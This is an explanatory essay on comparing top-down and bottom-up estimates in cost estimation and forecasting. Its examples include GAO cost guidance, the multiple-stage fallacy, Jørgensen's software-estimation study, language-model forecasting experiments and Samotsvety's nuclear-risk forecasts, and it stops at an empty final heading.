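# Cross-checking top-down and bottom-up estimates in forecasting

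## Top-down and bottom-up estimates, and why people compare them

Forecasters and cost estimators can estimate an uncertain quantity in two broad ways. To make a bottom-up estimate, they split the question into parts, estimate each part, and add or multiply the results. To make a top-down estimate, they estimate the whole directly, usually from how similar cases turned out. A cross-check means making both estimates, comparing them, and explaining any difference. US government guidance on cost estimation calls for a similar check, and people who forecast politics and technology have adopted versions of it.

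Suppose a company wants an online booking system. Its developers list the tasks and price them: $15,000 for design, $20,000 for the database, $30,000 for the screens customers see, $15,000 for payments and $20,000 for testing. The sum, $100,000, is a bottom-up estimate. The company has paid for three similar systems before, at $140,000, $150,000 and $190,000, and their average of $160,000 is a top-down estimate. Those three projects are the reference class, the set of past cases the estimator treats as similar to the new one.

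The two estimates differ by $60,000, so the company looks through its old accounts for the reason. It finds that moving customer records out of the previous system cost about $25,000 on every project, and the developers left this task off their list. The most expensive project also included a $45,000 phone app, which nobody wants this time. Adding the missing task raises the bottom-up estimate to $125,000, and removing the app lowers the top-down estimate to $145,000. The company may never explain the remaining $20,000.

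When the estimate is a probability, forecasters usually multiply the probabilities of the parts. Say the company hopes to launch by December. The developers put the chance of finishing the code in time at 80%, and the chance of then passing a security review in time at 75%. The 75% is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one event given that another has happened. Multiplying gives a 60% chance of launching on schedule. But only one of the three earlier projects launched on schedule, so the base rate (how often the outcome occurred in the reference class) is one in three. Three cases are weak evidence, but a gap that wide is probably worth discussing.

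A top-down estimate can also be made without records. For example, a manager might read the specification and guess that the whole project will cost $130,000, without splitting it into parts. An estimate like this, based only on direct judgement, is called a holistic estimate.

### The inside view and the outside view

Much of the literature instead uses a pair of terms from psychology. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. For a new novel, singular information includes its author, style and plot, while distributional information includes how well novels sell. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people tend to rely on singular information even when it is scanty, and neglect distributional information. They described an "internal approach",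 in which the forecaster considers the parts of the specific problem, and an "external approach", in which the forecaster treats the problem as one of many and asks how long such projects usually take. They had some experience of using their methods, but warned that nobody had evaluated them systematically.

In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo recalls coming up with the terms "inside view" and "outside view" with Kahneman in about 1993. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traced overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view. Kahneman has credited the terms to himself and Tversky, perhaps because the idea had already appeared in 1977 under slightly different names.

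In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman gives the standard example from his own experience. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the textbook would take, and the answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished. Of those that had, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the textbook, which nobody ever used, eight years later.

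Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. Fox's first guess seems more telling, because it was well within the group's range even though Fox knew the history. Fox had not connected that history to the forecast until someone asked. The team carried on as before even after noticing the gap, which shows a limit of any method of this kind.

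It is tempting to treat bottom-up as another name for the inside view and top-down as another name for the outside view. They do often go together. Kahneman and Tversky observed that asking what a new product will cost may lead an expert to break the total into components, while asking by what percentage it will exceed its budget is likely to bring other projects' overruns to mind. Still, one pair of terms is about whether the forecaster splits the question, and the other is about what evidence the forecaster uses. The booking system could have had any of four estimates:

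| | From the details of this case | From the record of similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Split into parts** | Developers price each task from the specification | Developers price each task at its average cost in the three old projects |
| **Taken whole** | A manager reads the specification and guesses a total | The company averages the totals of the three old projects |

Kahneman's team belongs on the left-hand side, but not clearly in the top row. Its members had a rough plan and knew how long two chapters had taken them, but nothing suggests that anyone listed the remaining tasks and added up the time each would take.

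People have since come to use the phrase "outside view" even more loosely. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo drew on his memory of hundreds of conversations to list the many things people had described to him as taking the outside view. Only one of them was reference class forecasting, which means computing a probability from how often similar events occurred. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the particular method instead.

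Even in the narrow sense, a top-down estimate requires someone to choose the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher predicting a book's sales, who could compare it with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels. The broadest class gives the best picture of how sales vary, but may be too mixed to help much in predicting this book's sales. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell more or less than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky lean towards books on the same topic, which is a judgement call. Top-down estimates therefore also involve subjective judgement, though it is less visible.

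### How cost estimators do it

The most explicit rules come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. It first published a cost guide in 2009, and the current edition is the *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020). The guide's chapter *Cost Estimating Methods* explains three common methods.

An analogy starts from the actual cost of a similar item and adjusts for the differences. If an existing engine with 12,000 pounds of thrust cost $5.2 million, and cost rises in proportion to thrust, a new engine with 16,000 pounds should cost 16,000/12,000 × $5.2 million, or about $6.9 million. The method is quick and needs little data, but it relies on a single past case, and GAO wants a compelling engineering reason for assuming proportionality.

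GAO notes that an engineering build-up, which adds together detailed estimates of labour and materials, is also called a bottom-up estimate. In its example, the estimator starts with the 2,000 hours that the sheet metal for an engine inlet took on the F/A-18 fighter. The estimator multiplies this by 1.2, a factor from the F/A-18's own record, to get 2,400 hours of hands-on work for the new aircraft, then by 1.48 to cover support staff, for a total of 3,552 hours. The estimator does this for every part and sums the results. The inputs to this bottom-up estimate come from a similar past case.

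The parametric method fits a formula to many past cases. One formula in the guide gives the cost of setting up a computer site as $82,800 plus $26,500 for each workstation, so a site with 40 workstations should cost $1,142,800. The formula was fitted to 11 data points, ranging from 7 to 47 workstations, and GAO warns against using it for a site with 2 or 200. GAO notes that people sometimes call this method top-down. The label fits when the formula covers a whole programme, but site set-up is only one item in a larger budget, and an estimator could include the $1,142,800 in a bottom-up total. Whether a parametric estimate or an estimate by analogy is top-down depends on the level at which someone applies the method.

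GAO has two rules about comparing estimates, which are easy to confuse. The first, from GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate and their Best Practices*, is that estimators should cross-check the major cost elements by estimating them again with a different method and seeing whether the results are similar. The programme's own staff can do this, one element at a time. This check is narrower than cross-checking the total, and the two methods need not be bottom-up and top-down.

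The second rule is that a group outside the acquiring organisation should make an independent cost estimate of the programme, and the two teams should then reconcile their figures. According to GAO's *Pulling the Point Estimate Together and Comparing to an Independent Cost Estimate*, the outside team should start from the same technical description and ground rules, but use different methods and, where possible, different data. Because outsiders rarely see a programme's daily workings, they usually have to estimate at a higher level or by analogy. Independent estimates therefore tend to be more top-down than the ones they test, though the rule doesn't require this.

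Such a comparison can expose a doubtful assumption. In 2004 the office running the Advanced Extremely High Frequency programme, a set of military communications satellites, estimated its cost at about $6 billion. The office assumed that the system would have ten times the capacity of its predecessor at half the cost and weight. The Pentagon's independent cost group estimated $8.7 billion, because weight data from earlier satellites showed that a programme could cut weight or raise the data rate but not do both at once. The Air Force also used weight to predict cost, so the two groups disagreed less about method than about that assumption. Decision-makers chose the lower estimate despite the evidence from earlier satellites.

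The comparison is less useful when the two teams have priced different things. For a Coast Guard icebreaker, one Navy office made the main estimate and another made an independent one, but the independent estimate used an earlier version of the ship's design. The teams met twice to reconcile their results before the design changed, and officials told GAO that the programme was moving too fast for another round afterwards. Some of the remaining difference arose because the estimates were for different designs.

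GAO reports that independent estimates of defence programmes are usually higher than the programme office's own and tend to be closer to the final cost. This is weak evidence about top-down estimates. GAO attributes much of the difference to the estimators' independence, since people with nothing at stake are slower to accept optimistic assumptions. Independent estimators also rely more on historical data, and we can't tell from this record how much each factor contributes.

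Programmes often skip these checks. GAO judges an estimate's credibility on four practices together: sensitivity analysis, risk analysis, cross-checks and comparison with an independent estimate. In *GAO Cost Guide and 10 Years of Cost Estimate Assessments*, Wilder and Leotta (2024) reviewed GAO's audits from 2014 to 2023. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for credibility was 2.3 across 92 reviews, against 3.0 for accuracy, 3.1 for documentation and 3.5 for comprehensiveness. Since a score of about 3.5 meets the standard and none can fall below 1, at most about half the programmes could have met the standard for credibility, and the real share was probably well below that. Of the 88 estimates that GAO assessed in full, only 6 met the standard in all four categories, and 15 more missed it only on credibility.

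These programmes are not typical, since Congress often asks GAO to look at ones that are risky or already in trouble. A low credibility score could also reflect a missing risk analysis as easily as a missing cross-check. Wilder and Leotta describe a specific case, a dry dock at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard whose cost grew fourfold in two and a half years. The estimate had no documented cross-checks, and the Navy had not commissioned an independent one. Leotta (2025), in *Behind the Scenes*, describes a Small Business Administration computer project that was estimated at about $19 million, largely from expert judgement and again with no cross-checks. In an earlier paper, *GAO Updated New and Coming Best Practice Guides*, Leotta (2019) suggested that such checks are missing because many agencies have no central cost-estimating office, no database of past costs, or nobody to make an independent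 estimate.

Transport planners took up the outside view more directly. The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg built a database of major projects, and Collins notes in *The outside view* that it was used to adjust the cost estimates for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram. In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use reference class forecasting in addition to their traditional methods, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*. In effect, it was advising planners to make both top-down and bottom-up estimates.

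### From budgets to forecasts

Among people who forecast world events, the best-known version of the advice comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He co-led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, and he called its most accurate participants superforecasters. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, ends with a list of commandments for forecasters. One is to break seemingly intractable problems into tractable sub-problems, and the next is to strike the right balance between the inside and outside views. Asked whether a particular American family owns a pet, for instance, a good forecaster starts from the share of American households that do, about 62% in the book, and then adjusts for what is known about this family.

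A forecaster who follows both commandments will often end up with one figure from the parts and another from the base rate, and then has to deal with the difference. Neither commandment is quite a cross-check by itself, because a forecaster could follow the first without estimating the whole directly, and the second is about adjusting a single estimate.

Samotsvety is a small forecasting team whose members have included Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland. It finished first among the teams in the 2020 and 2021 seasons of CSET-Foretell, a tournament on technology and security later renamed INFER. The team has also published forecasts of nuclear and AI risk, some of them as chains of conditional probabilities.

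People make a second estimate for two main reasons. The first is that it may catch mistakes. The developers in the booking example had no reason to look for a missing task until their total differed from the old accounts. For this purpose, the gap is useful because it leads somebody to investigate.

The other reason is that combining the estimates may cancel some of their errors, even if nobody finds out what the errors were. If the booking system ends up costing $135,000, the $100,000 estimate was $35,000 too low and the $160,000 estimate was $25,000 too high, but their average of $130,000 is only $5,000 too low. For either purpose, the second estimate has to add new information, and a developer who has already seen the $160,000 figure may pad the task list until the total matches. Magne Jørgensen, a software researcher who had teams try both approaches on real projects, therefore advises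 making the two estimates independently.

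## How each kind of estimate goes wrong, and which is more accurate

A bottom-up estimate can go wrong in its parts or in how it combines them. Errors behave differently in a sum, such as a budget, than in a product, such as the chance of launching on time. Top-down estimates mostly go wrong because the past cases are too few or too unlike the new one.

### Adding parts

When a forecaster adds up many parts, some of the errors cancel. Suppose a project has ten tasks of equal size, and the estimate for each is typically off by 30%. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by only about 9.5%. For n equal parts, each with relative error r, and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two parts, the relative error of the total is:

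r × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

This follows from the variance of a sum, which is the n separate variances plus n(n − 1) covariances, each ρ times one variance. Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the formula.

Errors on a single project are rarely independent, because the same optimistic team usually estimates every task. If the correlation ρ between task errors is 0.5, the total for ten tasks is off by about 22%, and splitting the work into a hundred tasks only reduces that to 21.3%. Errors also cancel less when one task is much larger than the others. If one of the ten tasks makes up half the cost, the total is off by about 16% even with no correlation.

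The formula assumes that the estimator has listed every part and is as likely to guess high as low. The developers in the booking example left out a $25,000 task, and they would have been $25,000 short however finely they divided the rest. People probably forget necessary tasks more often than they include unnecessary ones, so mistakes in the list tend to lower the total.

A bottom-up total can be more accurate than a direct estimate even if the parts are harder to judge than the whole. With ten parts of equal size whose errors are independent, the total is more accurate as long as the percentage error on each part is less than about 3.2 times that of the direct estimate. If the correlation between the parts' errors is 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.35 times.

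### Multiplying stages

Suppose an outcome requires five stages, each with a true probability of 75%, so the chance of passing all five is about 24%. A forecaster who puts every stage at 50% gets about 3%. Each estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, so the product is too low by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6. Errors in random directions partly cancel, but the product still becomes less accurate as stages are added. If each of the five estimates is independently too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.5.

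Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named the multiple-stage fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post about a forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's 50% for each of the two remaining stages.

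Yudkowsky's main criticism is that people fail to condition properly. The probability for each stage should assume that all the earlier ones have happened, and a candidate who has passed four hard tests is probably stronger than he first seemed. In an invented example, a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong, in which case he passes each stage with probability 90%, and an 80% chance of being weak, in which case he passes each with probability 40%. At the outset, his chance of passing any particular stage is 50%, but his chance of passing all six is about 11%, not the 2% that comes from multiplying six 50% chances. Once he has passed four, he has an 86% chance of being strong and a 72% chance of passing the other two. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition struggle to do so fully, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

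People also avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% for any stage can't give a ten-stage outcome more than an 11% chance, however likely it is. Yudkowsky thinks the markets' 74% implied something like 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention, figures that could easily have sounded overconfident. A sceptic can also lower the estimate by listing more stages.

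The last problem is that people ignore other routes to the outcome. Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the probability that every listed stage happens, which is lower than the probability of the outcome if some stages are optional. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case.

Multiplication itself is still valid. If an outcome requires A, B and C, its probability is exactly P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). The errors come from the numbers people put in, and one surprising nomination is weak evidence about how often those numbers are wrong. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low probability for Trump in 2015 may have been reasonable. It argues that Silver more likely erred in claiming that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have at most a 50% chance at each remaining one.

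Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a person frozen at death would later be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business covered only cases in which society had not collapsed first. He had also thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap computers. He saw only one realistic route to revival, and put the main alternative below 0.1%. He conceded that his first version had included too many catch-all categories, which together gave a 75% chance of failure for "other" reasons. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance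 what probability would make him sign up.

Kaufman's defence seems to show that he conditioned his probabilities, but it is less convincing on whether he conditioned them enough. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that his figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry, and most of the later probabilities would need to change. With about 30 stages, it is hard to make every such adjustment. Kaufman agrees that conditioning on surprises is difficult and that people should therefore trust these estimates less.

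Kaufman still thinks the method is useful, and notes that Yudkowsky gave only two examples of it failing. Businesses routinely multiply the rates for each step in a series to estimate what share of people will complete them all, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. That is probably true, but a business can often measure those rates, and nobody can for cryonics. The same dispute has arisen over Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises.

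People can make the opposite mistake when they list many routes to an outcome, any one of which would be enough. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the outcome has about a 10% chance. Someone who finds 1% too confident and gives each route 5% will get about 40%. This error is harder to spot because people seldom calculate the total chance. They more often say that something could happen in many ways, which leaves the listener thinking it is likely.

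### Choosing the wrong comparison

Silver's forecast also had a top-down basis. According to Fortune (2016), he and his team compared Trump with earlier candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, who had soon faded. A reader commenting on a blog post by Sam Wang, who ran a poll-based forecasting site at Princeton, wrote that when Silver later explained his mistake, he cited six to eight such candidates, all of whom lost. Six to eight cases are too few to show that a probability is small. If candidates like these won 20% of the time, all eight would still lose about 17% of the time.

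One standard correction is to add one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record, which turns no wins in eight into 10% and no wins in six into 12.5%. Silver said afterwards that his starting probability should have been 10–12%. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) doubted that anyone could justify such a precise range, and suspected that Silver would not have revised the figure if Trump had lost. Wang had relied on polls, which he thought had pointed clearly to Trump for months. The estimates from the stages and from past candidates both gave Trump little chance, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem.

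A large reference class can mislead too. In 2023 the US Supreme Court decided *Moore v. Harper*, a case about whether North Carolina's highest court could throw out the state legislature's congressional map. Greg Justice, a forecaster at Samotsvety, had given an 81% chance that the justices would overturn the state court's ruling, but they upheld it. *Forecasts on Moore v Harper from Samotsvety* had described the 81% as very close to the base rate for state court cases.

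In Samotsvety's *1-Year Post-mortem Analysis* (2023), Justice explains that the Supreme Court upholds state courts in only 24% of the cases it hears. He tried four other base rates from the 2017 to 2021 terms:

- It upheld the lower court in 25% of cases decided by 5–4 or 6–3.
- It did so in 22% of civil rights cases.
- It upheld 17% of the liberal decisions it reviewed.
- It leaned in a liberal direction in 41% of its rulings.

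All four would have pointed the wrong way. They come from overlapping sets of cases before the same court, so they aren't four independent warnings.

Justice concludes that a base rate fails when the case has a feature that is rare in the reference class and strongly affects the outcome. In this case, overturning the ruling would have been unusually disruptive, and the justices could not find a clear rule to replace it. They had discussed that difficulty at length in oral argument, so he could have noticed it in time. Instead he concentrated on their ideology and lowered the chance of an upheld ruling from 24% to 19%, when he now thinks he should have raised it. He also suspects that doing more research made him more confident, although little of it was relevant. An event with a 19% chance should happen about one time in five, so the result alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad. The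 evidence he overlooked is a stronger reason to think it was, though such evidence is easier to find in hindsight.

### Experiments with people

The most detailed comparison on real projects comes from Jørgensen (2004), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*. He paid a large consultancy in Norway for the time of seven teams, each with a project manager and one or two developers. Every team estimated two real projects that its members knew nothing about, one bottom-up and the other top-down. Project A had taken 1,340 hours of work and project B took 766. The teams read the specification for half an hour, then had about 90 minutes for a bottom-up estimate or 60 for a top-down one. Their best guesses, in hours, with the size of the error in brackets, were:

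| Team | Project A (actual: 1,340) | Project B (actual: 766) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom-up: 1,920 (43%) | Top-down: 1,344 (75%) |
| 2 | Bottom-up: 1,054 (21%) | Top-down: 960 (25%) |
| 3 | Bottom-up: 1,152 (14%) | Top-down: 860 (12%) |
| 4 | Bottom-up: 1,496 (12%) | Top-down: 1,600 (109%) |
| 5 | Top-down: 2,200 (64%) | Bottom-up: 1,168 (52%) |
| 6 | Top-down: 540 (60%) | Bottom-up: 760 (1%) |
| 7 | Top-down: 1,500 (12%) | Bottom-up: 1,070 (40%) |

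On project A, bottom-up estimates were off by 23% on average and top-down estimates by 45%. On project B, the errors were 31% and 55% respectively. But teams 3 and 7 were each only 12% off with their top-down estimates, and they were the only teams to recall similar projects and how much work those had taken. The other five teams' top-down estimates were off by 67% on average. Of these, teams 4 and 6 remembered a similar project but not its hours, and the other three remembered none. Jørgensen therefore recommends estimating bottom-up unless the estimators know of a very similar project.

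That advice is sensible, but it rests on two successful teams. Jørgensen ran no significance tests because he had designed the study to explore how teams estimate, not to determine which method is better. The participants were used to working bottom-up, and several teams that found no comparable project broke the instructions by estimating some of the parts before choosing a figure by intuition. The company's database of past projects was also hard to search, and a better one might have improved the top-down estimates.

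Another reason to doubt the bottom-up advantage is that estimates from both methods were too high on average for both projects, perhaps because these projects were smaller than the company's usual work. When estimates run high, forgetting a task brings the total closer to the truth. Jørgensen points out that this may have made the bottom-up method look better than it is, and the advantage could disappear on projects that people tend to underestimate.

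The recordings also suggest anchoring, where an early number pulls later judgements towards it. Before team 5 started its bottom-up estimate of project B, its members shared gut feelings of more than 2,000 hours. Their final estimate was 1,168 hours, about 50% too high, and both members still thought it was too low. Jørgensen can't be sure that the first guess was responsible. Neither method made the teams better at judging their own uncertainty. On average, they gave their ranges an 86% chance of containing the true figure, but only three of the seven ranges did under each method.

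Jørgensen describes earlier studies of software estimation with conflicting results. Moløkken (2002) found that professionals who worked bottom-up were more over-optimistic than those who worked top-down. But 90% of people in technical roles chose to work bottom-up and 75% of those in non-technical roles chose top-down, so the difference may reflect the people as much as the method. Connolly and Dean (1997) found that splitting the task improved accuracy in one experiment but not in another.

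Research on other kinds of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Jørgensen cites Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) and a 2001 review by MacGregor for the finding that decomposition helps when people are very uncertain about the answer, but not when they already have a good idea of it. That fits the arithmetic of sums, since a poor direct estimate is easier to improve on, and it fits the two teams that remembered a similar project and so had less to gain from splitting the work. Jørgensen also cites work suggesting that too detailed a breakdown can bring irrelevant knowledge to mind. On this evidence, neither method is more accurate in general, and much depends on whether the estimator knows of a closely similar case.

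### Tests on language models

Researchers can make larger comparisons with a language model because they can give it hundreds of questions. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch, 2026) tested subquestions on 500 forecasting questions about events in late 2025. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Adding this material to the original research improved the Brier score of Gemini 3 Pro's final forecasts from 0.141 to 0.132. In repeated random resamples of the questions, the version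 with subquestions did better 94.4% of the time.

This suggests, but doesn't show, that splitting a question makes forecasts more accurate. The version with subquestions used more research, gathered two days later, when more news was available. Gemini also treated the subforecasts as background and did not have to multiply them, so the test provides little evidence about bottom-up estimates in the strict sense. The whole gain came from better calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. The model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

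In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 different prompts, including a plain control. Asking for the base rate first improved the Brier score by 0.011 in their main analysis, which was not statistically significant. A simpler analysis found a significant improvement of 0.016, but it ignored that all four models had answered the same questions. Asking the models to break the event into parts worsened the score by 0.007, and asking for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several guessed quantities, worsened it by 0.008. Neither result was distinguishable from no effect, although both prompts moved the forecasts further from 50%.

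In a second experiment, which added two reasoning models, combining the base-rate prompt with step-by-step reasoning gave no improvement. Superforecasters wrote another prompt, which had the models name two or three related statements and describe how the odds would change if each were true. This prompt made the models significantly less accurate. These results suggest that base rates help a little at most, and that instructions to decompose don't help. The models were weak forecasters by current standards, with average scores of about 0.21, so newer ones may respond differently.

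Decomposition could also disappoint because forecasters choose the wrong parts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the subquestions on which their own repeated forecasts would disagree. They then compared those forecasts to find the actual disagreements, and grouped similar subquestions. For 59 basketball games, only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual disagreements, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%.

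In the Metaculus test, the model that named the subquestions did not have the web research behind the forecasts, which may explain some of the mismatch. In the basketball test, it had the same scouting reports as the forecasting model and still did worse than chance. Reber and colleagues did not measure whether better subquestions would make forecasts more accurate. Their method also would not count a subquestion that every forecast answers the same way, even though such a subquestion can matter a great deal.

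## Turning two estimates into one

Neither method is reliably more accurate, so a forecaster who has made both estimates can't simply keep the better one. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Make the two estimates separately, and write both down before comparing them.
2. Check that they answer the same question, with the same time period and the same definition of the outcome.
3. Find the part or the past case that accounts for most of the gap.
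4. Correct whatever turns out to be wrong, in either estimate.
5. Combine the corrected estimates if they still disagree.

The booking system shows why it helps to correct the estimates before combining them. Averaging the two original estimates gives $130,000, which still contains half of each mistake, while averaging the corrected ones gives $135,000.

Making the two estimates separately helps keep one from anchoring the other. If they are far apart and accuracy matters, *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) suggests gathering more information or bringing in another independent expert. Otherwise, a simple average will do.

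The developers should change the price of a task only for a reason that concerns that task. If they raised every price by 60%, their total would match the top-down estimate of $160,000. But their list would still leave out the work of moving customer records, and the top-down estimate would still include a share of a phone app that nobody wants. The match would also give the company no evidence that either estimate is right, because the developers would have matched any top-down figure it gave them.

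Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, similarly point out that anyone can make inconsistent probability judgements consistent by changing them arbitrarily. They also criticise analysts who collect only as many judgements as their model needs, so that no conflict can appear. In one of their examples, a US defence official wanted to know how many Soviet soldiers were in Eastern Europe in November 1977. He could multiply the figure from a thorough 1976 study by the growth since then, or divide a reliable count for one part of Poland by that area's share of the total. The methods gave quite different answers, which he would not have known if he had stopped after the first.

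### A forecast of nuclear war

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear strike on London within a month. Eight forecasters, three of them from outside the team, estimated the probabilities of four successive steps leading to such a death. Multiplying their pooled estimates gives 0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78, or about 24 in a million. The team did not recommend leaving London.

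J. Peter Scoblic, who studies nuclear weapons at the think tank New America, reviewed the forecast and made his own:

| | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia have a nuclear exchange within the month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| An informed resident fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| A person still in London dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
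| Result | 24 in a million | 370 in a million | 15 |

Nobody has ever attacked London with a nuclear weapon, so the team had no base rate for checking the whole estimate. It did have a rough check on the first link, a model Nuño Sempere built from Laplace's rule. The rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s events in n trials, the same correction that turns no wins in eight into 10%. Sempere counted from 1953, and no exchanges in 69 years gives 1/71, which is about 1.4% a year or 0.118% a month. He halved the monthly figure because he thought the rule tends to overestimate, and got 0.059%, close to the panel's 0.067%.

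The halving weakens this agreement. It was a panel member's judgement, and without it the model's figure is about 1.8 times the panel's. The model also averages over decades that were mostly calmer than March 2022, so if both figures were right, the panel's should probably have been well above the model's.

Scoblic at first understood two of the questions differently from the team. He took the last link to mean a single small "tactical" weapon, which he thought would kill about 8% of people in central London. After the team explained that it was including larger attacks, he accepted 78%. With 8%, his result would have been about 38 in a million, so the misunderstanding would have hidden most of the gap. For the evacuation question, he pictured people trying to leave once nuclear war had begun in Europe, while the team meant readers who would leave at earlier warning signs. Scoblic agreed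 that these readers would have a better chance, but wondered how many would follow their plan and stay away for months.

The team described the gap as roughly tenfold and attributed it to two causes. Evacuation accounted for a factor of about 3. The team thought a further factor of 1.5 to 3 could come from how estimates of the annual risk of a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia were averaged. These estimates, collected by the researcher Luisa Rodríguez, have an ordinary average of 0.38%, but the team preferred the geometric mean of odds, which gives 0.13%.

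The figures in the table don't fit that explanation well. The gap was about fifteenfold, and the largest part of it came from the chance of a strike on London, which is missing from the team's list. Scoblic also hadn't calculated his first link from Rodríguez's average, though he accepted that the better average would lower his figure somewhat. Even if he had adopted the team's numbers for both the first link and evacuation, his estimate would still have been 3.6 times higher than theirs.

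The remaining disagreement was about whether anyone can contain a nuclear war once it starts. The team argued that both sides in a war would want to avoid trading strikes on London and Moscow. It added that someone who knew only that there were four possible outcomes, ranging from an isolated accident to a wider war, would give each a 25% chance. Scoblic replied that this number depends on how people list the outcomes, because dividing "contained" into more cases makes a wider war look less likely. He also quoted the general in charge of US nuclear forces, who said in 2018 that their annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. Neither the team nor Scoblic had made an identifiable mistake to correct.

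Scoblic's more basic objection was that the first link has no historical analogue, which makes it as hard to estimate as the original question. He preferred to start with a conventional war between NATO and Russia, since the two have a long history of confrontations that stopped short of one. He put the chance of such a war within a year at 5% and the chance of it turning nuclear at 25%, which gives 1.25% a year. This improves only the first estimate, because the 25% has no precedent either. Scoblic based it on his own judgement and an informal survey of experts.

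### The October update

Samotsvety (2022) revisited the question in October with seven forecasters and a new chain of conditional probabilities. They gave a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, a 2.5% chance that nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine within another month, and a 14% chance that a weapon would hit London within a month after that. Multiplying these gives a 0.019% chance of a strike on London, compared with 0.012% in the March forecast. The team left evacuation and survival for readers to estimate.

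The forecasters also directly estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would hit London in October, and their pooled answer was 0.066%. This cross-check differed from the chain's result by a factor of 3.4. Sempere pointed out that the chain should have given the higher figure, because it allowed more time for each step. He thought a threefold difference was fairly normal for probabilities below 1%, and said he would give more weight to the chain.

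The gap exists partly because the chain covers only wars that begin with a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The panel put the chance of a strike on London without that first step at 0.006%, and adding that chance raises the chain's result to about 0.025%.

Some individual forecasters' two answers differed by more than the pooled figures do. The update lists every forecaster's answers, apparently in the same order each time. If so, three of the seven gave direct answers within a factor of two of their own chains, and the other four gave direct answers 8 to 48 times higher. Adding the risk that bypasses Ukraine removes the difference for two of those four, but the other two forecasters' answers still differ by factors of about 5 and 9. Comparing each person's two answers before pooling them would have been more useful, because those two forecasters could then have looked for the reason.

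The update also shows how easily people mistakenly compare answers to different questions. It lists Scoblic as giving a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, but his 5% was for a conventional war within a year.

### Rules for combining

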